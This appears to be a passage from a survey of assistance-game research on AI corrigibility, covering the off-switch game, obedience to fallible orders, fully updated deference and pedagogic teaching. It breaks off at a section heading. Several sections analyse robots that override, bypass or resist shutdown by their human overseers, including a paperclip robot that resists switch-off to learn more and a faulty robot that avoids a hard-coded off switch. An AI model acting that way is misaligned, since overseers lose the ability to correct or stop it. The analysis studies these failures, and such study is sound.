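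One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice if his beliefs are sound. Milli and colleagues defend disobedience on similar grounds for a robot that receives repeated orders. Neth accepts that overruling her is rational from Rob's point of view, but points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. Any prior that leaves some doubt will make the robot defer to people who never err, but once people make mistakes, whether it defers depends on which prior it has. A good prior over human values may be as hard to write down as the values themselves.

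*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's sign error leaves a robot believing that an action is worth 2 + 52θ when it is really worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is either 0 or 1. A safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty robot expects at least 2 from the action whatever θ is, so it still prefers the action after being ordered to shut down, and if θ is 1 the person loses 50. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help because the mistake is in how it calculates the action's value from θ. Δ measures what the robot expects to gain from deference, and a robot with false beliefs can expect to lose by accepting a correction that would have prevented the person's loss.

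When two robots share a human supervisor, a robot can become more willing to accept supervision as that person becomes less rational, which cannot happen with one robot and Boltzmann noise. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) calculated what two robots would do if each could either act or ask the same fallible person to choose for it. They found this effect for some beliefs in a case where the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted.

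### A person who cannot see everything

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, but a rational person may lack a fact that the robot has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the person rational and changes only what each player can see.

In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

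| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Someone with version 1.0 refuses because running the code would give an average payoff of −1, and someone with version 2.0 agrees because the average is +2. The overall expected payoff is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The person's best answers stay the same, but the expected payoff rises to 7/4 because older code now also runs on version 1.0. The best plan therefore has the assistant bypass a perfectly rational person half the time.

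Garber and colleagues proved that if one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, that player can safely make every decision. The original off-switch theorem is the special case in which that player is the person. When neither player knows everything relevant that the other knows, giving the person more information does not always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant should always ask if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but only half the time if the person knows the whole number. Letting the assistant send more messages can also reduce deference. Neither change can lower the expected payoff, because the players can always ignore what they have learned.

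Less deference is therefore not a failure in these examples if the payoffs capture everything the person cares about. Garber and colleagues doubt that payoffs usually would. They also leave open whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

The plan for the files works because the person and the assistant have coordinated. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows what can happen if they have not. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect that a bracket will give way. The operator cannot see this. She values the retrieval at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a fault at 30%. Her expected value is therefore +49, so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked her first.

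Asking would lose 100 in time and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack will probably fall. The operator reasons correctly from the information she has. But if she understood that the robot asks only when something is wrong, she would stop it, and Tong calculates that the pair would gain 96 on average compared with a robot that never asks. No value of β describes this failure, because it comes from the operator not knowing what a question from the robot means.

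### Noise and bias

The Boltzmann assumption explains why a robot need not obey a toddler, but it also yields a new formal prediction. Any robot that favors one option will tolerate only so much human error before it stops deferring, and this limit depends in a calculable way on how sure the robot is. The rational version of the game has no such limit. The evidence for the prediction consists of proofs and simulations, not experiments with real people.

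Boltzmann noise is a narrow model of human error. A Boltzmann-rational person with any β above 0 is more likely than not to be right about each action, and the model treats every inconsistency as an error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) allows for a person who has no preference between two options because the two cannot be compared. If forced to choose, this person may choose differently on different days. A robot that assumes noise will take them for a poor judge, and so have less reason to defer to them.

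Systematic error causes the opposite problem. Suppose a person distrusts machines and allows an action only if it is worth at least 1.5. In the example of the action worth +1 or −2, they always block it, so waiting is worth 0 to the robot, while acting would have been worth 0.4. Δ is therefore −0.4, which is worse than the −0.2 for a person who decides by tossing a coin. But the distrustful person is consistent, and a robot that mistook consistency for a high β would calculate a Δ of nearly +0.4 and let them decide. The formula for Δ can account for this bias if the robot knows about it in advance, but whether the robot could learn about it by watching the person is a separate problem.

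## When should a robot disobey an order from a fallible person?

The robot in the off-switch game has to accept the person's decision once it has asked for one. Milli and colleagues' model gives the robot more freedom. The person orders an action, and the robot treats the order as evidence about what the person wants before deciding for itself what to do. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should give up control when its owner tries to take over because the car is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

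### Orders as evidence

Milli and colleagues analyse a game played in rounds. In each round the robot faces a new set of possible actions, the person orders one of them, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. The reward for an action a is a weighted sum of its features, θ · φ(a), where φ(a) lists measurable features, such as the length and price of a journey, and θ lists how much the person cares about each. The person chooses orders by the Boltzmann rule. The robot's action in one round does not affect later rounds.

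The robot's obedience is the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects compared with always following orders. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of 0, so it must sometimes disobey to gain anything from autonomy.

Suppose a robot books trains. It starts with a probability of 0.9 that the person wants the morning train (A) and 0.1 that they want the evening train (B). The right train is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The person orders B. By Bayes' rule, the odds that they really want A are

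P(wants A | ordered B) / P(wants B | ordered B) = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(−β) = 9e^(−β)

A Bayesian robot obeys if these odds are below 1, which requires β to be above ln 9, or about 2.2. A person with that β orders the right train 90% of the time, so the robot follows the surprising order only if the person is more reliable than the robot's own first guess.

| β | Chance the person orders the train they want | Probability of wanting A after ordering B | Bayesian robot books |
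|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | A |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | A |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | B |

If β is 1, the robot books A after any single order. Its obedience is 0.68 because the person orders A 68% of the time. It books the right train 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a robot that always obeys, so its autonomy advantage is 0.17. However, after three orders for B and none for A, it books B.

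### When the best robot always obeys

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot acts on the average of θ under its current beliefs. On average it never does worse than an obedient robot, since it could always choose to obey. Both results hold only if the robot's beliefs are correct given the evidence.

They also proved that this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the person is rational. If the person never errs, the latest order is the best action under every θ that is still possible, and therefore under their average. If the person does err, the robot's estimate eventually settles on the true θ, after which it can recognise and decline mistaken orders.

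In the off-switch game, an unsure robot defers to anyone whose β is above a threshold. The robot's uncertainty in that game is fixed in advance, but here it shrinks with every order, so the robot will eventually know enough to refuse the person's mistaken orders, however rare they are.

A robot can gain more in the long run from disobeying a less rational person, who makes more mistakes for it to correct. But each of that person's orders also carries less information, so the gain takes longer to appear. Milli and colleagues saw both effects in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, with θ and the features drawn at random. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule, so the results are not evidence about real people.

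### A robot that need not know β

Computing a full set of beliefs about θ can take a great deal of computation, so Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that needs less. It ignores the prior and picks the θ under which the orders so far were most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate). In the train example, for any β above 0, someone who wants B is more likely to order B than someone who wants A, so this robot always obeys the first order.

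In general, the maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. To see why, suppose that some θ makes the ordered action the best one. Multiplying that θ by a large enough number raises the probability of the order above one half. The maximum-likelihood estimate must make the order at least as probable as that, and under the Boltzmann rule an action with more than half the probability has to be the best. (The proof needs a generous cap on the size of θ, because otherwise the estimate would grow without limit.)

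The maximum-likelihood robot gives people the benefit of the doubt, which makes its first booking less accurate. With a person whose β is 1, that booking is right 73% of the time, compared with 90% for the Bayesian robot. But unlike the Bayesian robot's actions, the maximum-likelihood robot's actions do not depend on the β it assumes. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the product of β and the differences in value matters. Values here are the weighted sums θ · φ(a), so the orders can determine only the product βθ. The robot finds the product that fits best and divides it by its assumed β to get θ. If it doubles β, every weight in θ halves. Length and price then each seem to matter half as much, but the ranking of the journeys stays the same, so the robot makes the same choice. Nobody can therefore patch this robot's behaviour by adjusting β, or blame a bad result on a wrong β.

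The same ambiguity arises wherever researchers use this kind of choice rule. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves like an erratic player in a high-stakes one. They resolve this by fixing the overall size of the reward. If they choose the wrong size, their estimate of rationality is wrong but the relative weights are still correct. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) instead sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1.

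The train example also uses values of 0 and 1, which gives β a definite meaning there. A prior over θ has a similar effect because it makes some sizes of θ more plausible than others. The Bayesian robot weighs the orders against that prior, so it needs a measure of how reliable they are.

A wrong β can therefore make the Bayesian robot do worse, especially if it is too high. If the person's true β is 1 and the robot assumes 3, it obeys every order and loses 0.17 per first booking, compared with a robot that knows the true value. If the true β is 3 and the robot assumes 1, it loses only 0.05. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it in simulated navigation tasks. They recommend measuring β by first asking the person to pursue a goal that the robot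 already knows.

The maximum-likelihood robot's protection is also limited to cases where all orders share a single β. If someone gives some orders carefully and others carelessly, the robot has to distinguish them, because their relative weights affect which θ fits best. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, report that developers who train language models on human comparisons typically use one fixed β. Their alternative lowers β for each comparison that a separate language model judges likely to reflect a cognitive bias. The benefit depends on that model's judgments, so the method replaces one assumption about people with another.

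### Missing features

A mistake about which features matter is more serious. Suppose a lamp has dim, medium and bright settings, and a robot assumes that a setting's value is proportional to its brightness. Whatever weight the robot puts on brightness, medium is never the single best setting. If the person likes medium, orders it ten times, and orders bright once by mistake, the maximum-likelihood estimate is a small positive weight on brightness, so the robot chooses bright every time. If the robot had a second feature, such as the square of the brightness, it could represent a preference for medium.

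In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have. Their autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning people would have been better off with blind obedience. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct list and still eventually reached the maximum advantage.

Each feature adds another way for an order to make sense. With ten actions and one feature, only the two actions at the extremes can be best, so the robot will treat any of the other eight orders as a mistake. With nine or more features that vary independently, each of the ten actions is best for some θ. Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

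The link between a robot's obedience and the richness of its model is a new formal prediction in the sense Lakatos's test requires. Researchers introduced fallible orders to show why a robot might refuse one. That problem did not involve the link, and nothing in the off-switch game suggests it.

A robot can also test its own list of features. Milli and colleagues had it obey the first ten orders regardless and check whether it would have obeyed each one had that order come first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have, provided people rarely order an action that no θ could make best. If the robot finds too often that it would have disobeyed, it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this robot outperformed the ordinary one when features were missing and did as well when none were. But by the same geometry, a robot that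 has nine of the ten features would pass the test, because it can explain any single order.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat a low β as a sign that the robot's model is inadequate. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm downwards to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance from the table. The robot estimates β together with θ, and finds that the pushes look almost random under every θ it can consider. Its estimate of β is therefore low, and it learns little from the pushes instead of drawing a wrong conclusion. The method can fail when the model is flexible enough to explain a few pushes by accident, because the robot may then mistake a missing feature for slight noise.

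### Carey's objection

All these safeguards assume that the rest of the robot works. Carey argues that an off switch is needed most when other parts of the robot fail. The theorem that autonomy never hurts on average holds only if the robot's beliefs about θ are correct, and a programming error can make them wrong from the start.

Carey considers a game in which 10% of robots have the sign error described earlier. For half of those robots, θ has the value that makes the error disastrous, so 5% of games end in a loss of 50. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person has no strategy that gives the game a positive expected value. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot can choose whether to follow it.

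Engineers could instead hard-code the robot to obey that command. The person can then achieve an average of 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the command works. In a variant where it can avoid them, the faulty robot does. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward made even the working robots shut down when they should have carried on. A reward that exactly replaced what the robot would lose by shutting down worked if avoiding the button made the robot worse off, but failed if avoiding it brought even a small benefit.

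The trial period also fails to catch some faults. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one, records both under the same name, and always performs the bad one. The person keeps ordering the good action. The robot predicts every order perfectly, passes the trial, and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, nobody can turn the robot off.

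Carey would therefore make shutdown depend on a small module whose code engineers can verify, and design the rest of the system to have no incentive to remove the module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach that gives the robot separate rewards and ranks the safety rewards above the task reward. Neither proposal assumes that a robot will defer just because it has a good enough model of the person.

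Adam Gleave, who wrote *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* with Rachel Freedman, replies that every method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. He also doubts that strict deference is desirable. A household robot that asked permission before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate would be safe but practically useless. This is a good defence of the model as an account of helpful behaviour, but it does not answer Carey, who is concerned with cases where the implementation is already wrong and the person needs a last resort.

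### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even when the code contains no errors. A robot that defers because the person knows something it doesn't will have no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a robot that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it could act on its best guess, hedge between colours, or accept shutdown. But it expects to do better by resisting, finding out the colour, and then making the paperclips. A robot that foresees this has a reason to resist from the start, while it is still uncertain.

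Freedman and Gleave show how the incentive arises in a simple game. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1, and doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut off. If this were the only round, it would comply. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and ask about the other action. The robot complies again if the person can also answer "wait", because it can then infer from an order to shut off that neither action is worth taking. This fix relies on the person using the two answers correctly.

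Milli and colleagues had already proved that a robot which learns θ ends up obeying only the best orders. This result is close to the objection, but they counted it as an advantage. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such behaviour is "a feature" or "a bug", and cites Carey for the second view.

Astral Codex Ten prints Stuart Russell's replies alongside Yudkowsky's answers. Russell's main reply is that the paperclip robot has an absurd prior, which gives zero probability to people wanting anything except paperclips. A robot with a broad prior would keep observing and asking permission while it had more to learn. Russell adds that if the prior excluded people's true values but included a version only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

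Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops asking once it no longer expects worthwhile new evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule anyone can now write down would end up so far from human values that acting on its conclusions would be disastrous. Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

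If the prior includes the person's true values and the robot updates correctly, it refuses only mistaken orders, and Russell is right that refusing them is no great loss. The objection then depends on misspecification, as Carey's does. Russell's figure of 99.9% doesn't establish how likely that is, because it rests on the assumption that the error has little effect on what people get. Carey's robot had a single sign wrong, and the person lost 50 as a result.

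In the train example, enough orders for B will persuade the robot that the person wants B, provided it gives that possibility some probability and believes that the person chooses better than at random. If it gives the possibility zero probability, no number of orders will persuade it, and a robot that also has to estimate β can explain the orders only by concluding that the person chooses almost at random. A robot that accepted this conclusion would trust the person less each time they repeated the order. Bobu and colleagues would instead have the robot treat the conclusion as evidence against its own model.

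## What does a robot gain by assuming that people teach it?

The person in the obedience game orders whichever train they want without considering what the robot will conclude from the order. Someone who knew the robot was learning from them might act differently, for instance by choosing an action that only one goal could explain. The person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to do this whenever a better-informed robot would be more useful.

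A robot that assumes people act as if nobody were watching is called a literal robot. A pragmatic robot assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. A person who actually does this is called pedagogic.

### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small game about office supplies to prove that an expert demonstrator can do better by teaching. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The person first makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each on its own.

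An expert considers only the value of their own two items. They make two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. A literal robot interprets the two items using this rule, so it makes 90 more staples after two staples, 90 more paperclips after two paperclips, and 50 more of each after one of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so the expert makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.51 = 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Giving up 0.02 at the start gains 4.08 overall. A person who understands the robot will therefore make one of each whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

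The theorem establishes only that such games exist. In this one, θ falls in that range only 11% of the time, and teaching raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3. All of that improvement comes from the change in the person's behaviour, and the robot gains nothing here by expecting a teacher. A pragmatic robot that saw one of each would conclude that θ was somewhere in the range, rather than exactly 0.5, but it would still make 50 of each.

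Teaching made a much larger difference in a simulated navigation task. A person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot steers itself for the second half. The reward at each place depends on the distance to 3 or 10 known points, and θ lists how attractive or unattractive each point is. The robot is literal throughout and uses a standard IRL method that applies something like the Boltzmann rule to whole paths.

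The simulated expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The simulated teacher chooses the path with the highest score on

θ · φ(path) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(path)‖²

The first term is the reward collected along the path, where φ(path) adds up the features of the places the path visits. In the second term, φ_θ is the feature total the robot expects, on average, from a person with goal θ, so the teacher loses points for a path that would mislead the robot. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up for clarity. In one example with two attractive areas, the teacher visits both.

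Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two on 500 randomly drawn values of θ for each number of features. Regret is the reward the robot loses in the second half by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value.

| | Expert, 3 features | Teacher, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Teacher, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the estimate of θ | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

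With 10 features, the teacher cut the robot's regret by almost three quarters while hardly improving its estimate of θ. A single short path can convey the numbers that matter for deciding where to go, even though it cannot convey all ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted from these results that people experienced with such systems will give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, rather than demonstrations that earn the most reward. The prediction follows from the shared reward and from the assumption that users understand how the robot learns, and an experiment with people could refute it.

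### A cook who teaches and makes mistakes

The teachers in the office-supplies game are perfectly rational. Fisac and colleagues wanted to model a person who teaches but also errs, and based their model on a psychological model of teaching by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. In that psychological model, the teacher aims to make the learner believe the right thing. The person in the assistance game only wants the task to go well, and so teaches only to the extent that informing the robot helps the task.

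The difficulty is a regress. The robot's belief depends on what it thinks the person is trying to convey, which depends on what the person thinks the robot will conclude, and so on. Two equations express the problem. If b is the robot's current belief, the person chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a; θ))

and the robot then updates its belief to

b′(θ) ∝ P(a | s, b, θ) × b(θ)

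These look like the ordinary Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule, except that Q now depends on b. Q measures how well the team will do after action a, including what the robot will do once its belief has changed to b′. So Q depends on b′, b′ depends on the person's probabilities, and those probabilities depend on Q. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a set of values that satisfies all of these relations at once, by working backwards from the last step of the game.

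In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, so it concludes that the person wants soup and helps make it. A literal robot sees the same pause and fails to work out the recipe. The person acts the same way in both cases, so the entire gain here comes from how the robot interprets the action, unlike in the office-supplies game.

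They also calculated success rates for a kitchen with four recipes, all equally likely at the start.

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a literal robot | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic person with a pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 5 the teaching pair succeeds more often than a flawless expert paired with a literal robot. At β = 1 both pairs usually fail, because the person's choices are too erratic to convey a message. The two rows differ in both the person and the robot, so the table shows only the combined effect of changing both. Malik and colleagues separately studied how much a robot would gain by changing its assumption while the person behaved as before, using simulations and a small pilot with people.

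### Making the game solvable

Malik and colleagues mainly contributed a faster way to compute the solutions. In the original method, an imaginary coordinator gives the person a complete rule with one action for each possible goal, so the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. With two ingredients and the option of waiting, the person has three possible actions. For six recipes, that makes 3⁶ = 729 rules, and pairing each with the robot's three actions gives 2,187 options at every step.

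Malik and colleagues noticed that the search over rules is unnecessary. A planner that works backwards from the end of the game has already computed how the robot will respond to each action the person might take. Because the person knows θ, the planner can calculate the value of each action to someone with a given θ and predict which one they will choose. It then searches only over the robot's own three actions. They proved that this method still finds an optimal plan. It also works for a fallible person, provided the probability of each choice depends on those values, as it does under the Boltzmann rule.

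For two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe game in 0.31 seconds. With a third ingredient, the standard method had not finished after two hours, but the new one took five seconds.

This made it possible to study optimal teaching in games that had been too large to solve. In games with three ingredients, the optimal pair always cooked the right meal, whereas an expert with a literal robot failed up to half the time. The game with the sandwich and the tomato soup shows why. The sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot starts by preparing meat. An expert who wants soup might begin with any of the three ingredients, so a literal robot learns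 very little from seeing them prepare bread. In the optimal solution, the person prepares tomato if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but the robot understands it as "not soup", and the two finish the sandwich by preparing one unit of bread each.

In one solution to the game, a hungry person stands still in order to be understood. This prediction is surprising, and nobody built the model to explain it. But the pair could also finish either meal in two rounds by treating bread as the signal for a sandwich and tomato as the signal for soup. The model therefore predicts that people will send some distinctive signal, but not that they will do so by waiting.

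Large tasks still cannot be solved exactly. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, instead trained both teacher and learner by reinforcement learning. Their simulated robot arms arrange three blocks into any of 35 configurations. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving blue to green also puts it near red, so an observer cannot tell whether blue was meant to be next to green or next to red. Moving green to blue makes the goal clear because it leaves red behind.

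The teaching agent learned to choose clear demonstrations like this because it earned a bonus whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. The learning agent could earn the same kind of bonus. Together they learned faster than an ordinary teacher and learner, especially with few demonstrations. Neither agent was human, though, and their identical bodies and shared list of goals make it easier for a teacher to predict what a learner will infer.

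### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

The kitchen results compare average success rates. Lazarski and Fisac proved the stronger result that, with a literal robot, people in some situations can't get what they want no matter how rational they are.

Their example is a building task with four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth, each either at the side or on top. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

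Let b be the robot's initial probability that the person wants the wide shape, and suppose the person places a block at the side. A perfectly rational expert who wants the wide shape always does this. An expert who wants the tall shape has two equally good moves and does it half the time. By Bayes' rule, a literal robot's new belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.2, this is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it completes that shape by putting the last block on top. If the person places their own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape, because no expert who wanted the wide shape would do that. It then completes the tall shape by placing the last block at the side. So a person who wants the wide shape gets the tall one whatever they do. The same thing happens whenever b is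 below one third.

A higher β does not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect expert. The limit exists because any action a rational person would take for the wide shape is also one they might take for the tall shape. The robot in the drinks example reached the same limit when it considered that the person might like coffee and tea equally. Lazarski and Fisac's general formula covers any two goals that share a best action. If the true goal has k best actions and its rival has m, with k no greater than m, the robot's belief in the true goal stops at mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is below 1 as long as the rival had some initial probability.

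### How one round of reasoning removes the limit

Lazarski and Fisac get past the limit with a short chain of imagined players, each of whom responds to the one before.

- H0 is a person who ignores the robot and follows the Boltzmann rule on the task alone.
- R1 is a literal robot. It assumes the person is H0, and it also makes some mistakes of its own.
- H2 is a pedagogic person, who predicts how R1 will respond and chooses accordingly.
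- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is H2. This is the robot that engineers would build.

Suppose b is 0.2, each correct block scores 1 and each wrong block scores −1. R1's rationality parameter is also 1. If the person puts a block at the side, R1 usually puts the last block on top, but puts it at the side 34% of the time. If the person puts a block on top, R1 is certain that they want the tall shape and makes the wrong move only 12% of the time. H2 can use these probabilities to calculate the value of each first move.

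| The person wants | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape should still place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape used to be indifferent, but now has a reason to place one on top, because R1 will then be more certain of the goal and less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side was ambiguous only because people who wanted the tall shape might also put one there. An H2 who wants the tall shape would not, so as β grows, R3's belief in the wide shape after seeing a block at the side tends to 1 for any nonzero prior.

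The chain could continue with a person who responds to R3, a robot that responds to that person, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac proved that it can stop at R3 if the game is "action-separable". This means that no signal is among H2's best for more than one goal, and that after sending a signal, the team can still do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold, a perfectly rational H2 and R3 do as well as a fully informed team. No pair can do better, so neither player could gain by changing their behaviour. The time needed to check the conditions and compute the strategies grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions for each player.

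### What the result requires

The theorem describes the limit as β grows without bound. When the person is fallible, the pragmatic robot's advantage depends heavily on its prior. The formulas give these beliefs in the wide shape after one block at the side, with b = 0.2 and the same R1 as before.

| β of the pedagogic person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot's belief | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

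The literal robot can never assign the right shape a probability above 0.33. The pragmatic robot assigns it a probability above one half, and so builds it, once β exceeds about 2.7. At that level, a person who wants the tall shape still places their block at the side almost a quarter of the time, so the threshold is not extreme.

If the robot starts with a belief of only 0.01 in the wide shape, R1 is nearly as sure of the tall shape after a block at the side as after a block on top, so a person who wants the tall shape gains less than 0.02 by choosing the clearer move. R3 can rely on them to notice such a small difference only if β is about 270. Changing R1's noise level lowers this figure only slightly. Under the theorem, a person can correct any initial belief, but the robots that most need correction require an almost perfect teacher.

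The signal also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. If R1 were perfectly rational and b were below one third, it would complete the tall shape after either move. A person would then have no reason to prefer either move, whichever shape they wanted, so their choice of move would not reveal that shape. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge this, so they have H2 respond to a noisy robot. They show that when b is below one third, β has to grow exponentially as R1 becomes more rational. The real pair can communicate because both imagine a robot that makes more mistakes than the real one.

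Many games are not action-separable. A separate signal for every goal requires at least as many actions as goals, so the Minecraft game, with about 10^400 house plans, is not action-separable when treated as a one-step problem. The office-supplies game isn't either, because it has three actions for a continuous range of goals, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up a little reward to send the clearer signal. Even the building game is action-separable only once two blocks are in place, because the first block is the same for both shapes. Lazarski and Fisac do not analyze games in which a signal only narrows down the possibilities, leaving them for later work.

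Lazarski (2026) describes the resulting robot as "corrigible by design" in *One Step to Alignment*, the undergraduate thesis that preceded the paper. This means that the person can redirect the robot to any goal it has considered. That is weaker than the property Carey wanted, an off switch that works even if the robot's list of goals or its code is wrong. The evidence consists entirely of proofs and calculated curves for the building game, which no human participants played.

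### Agreeing on what a signal means

A robot gains from expecting a person to teach it only if both use the same code. Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a person who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. If the robot takes blue to mean red and red to mean blue, and the person knows this, the reversed code also works. The equations have a solution for each code and cannot be used to predict which one a person will use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had set this problem aside in 2016 by assuming, for their optimal policies, that the two players can coordinate before the person learns θ.

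One answer is to rely on what seems natural. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot confer often converge on an option that stands out, such as noon for a meeting. In Lazarski and Fisac's chain, the option that stands out is the behavior of a person who ignores the robot. A block at the side comes to mean the wide shape because someone building the wide shape would put one there anyway. This is plausible for two shapes, but it assumes that real people start from the same place and take the same number of steps.

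Another answer is to let the pair learn a code through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a repeated game in which the person's goal can change between rounds. The assistant keeps a separate record for each action the person might take, and learns which response has worked well recently. Because it sees the rewards, it doesn't need a theory of why the person acts as they do. The person computes a good plan for both players, follows their own half, and changes the plan rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

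They proved that the pair's average reward will eventually reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned. Halving the shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two agree beforehand on a way for the person to announce a new plan through a string of actions.

The 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a code. The assistant can have only one response to each of the person's actions, so a code is a limited set of action-and-response pairs, and the person picks whichever pair suits the current goal. Finding the best set is like choosing a few sites for fire stations to cover as many houses as possible. Each new site adds less than the last, and efficient methods can guarantee about 63% of the best coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share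 in every assistance game, unless RP and NP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different, are the same.

This arrangement moves the demanding assumption from the robot to the person. The robot can use almost any standard learning method that adapts to change, but the person has to solve an optimisation problem for both players and revise the plan on a schedule that the robot can follow. A person could follow this procedure, but cooks or builders who have never seen the algorithm will teach however comes naturally.

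## What happens when the teaching assumption meets real people?

A pragmatic robot benefits from being taught only if the person teaches the way it expects, as simulated people are designed to do. From 2016, psychologists and computer scientists collected demonstrations from real people who were trying to teach, which let researchers test both kinds of robot on human rather than simulated behaviour.

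### Doing a task and showing it

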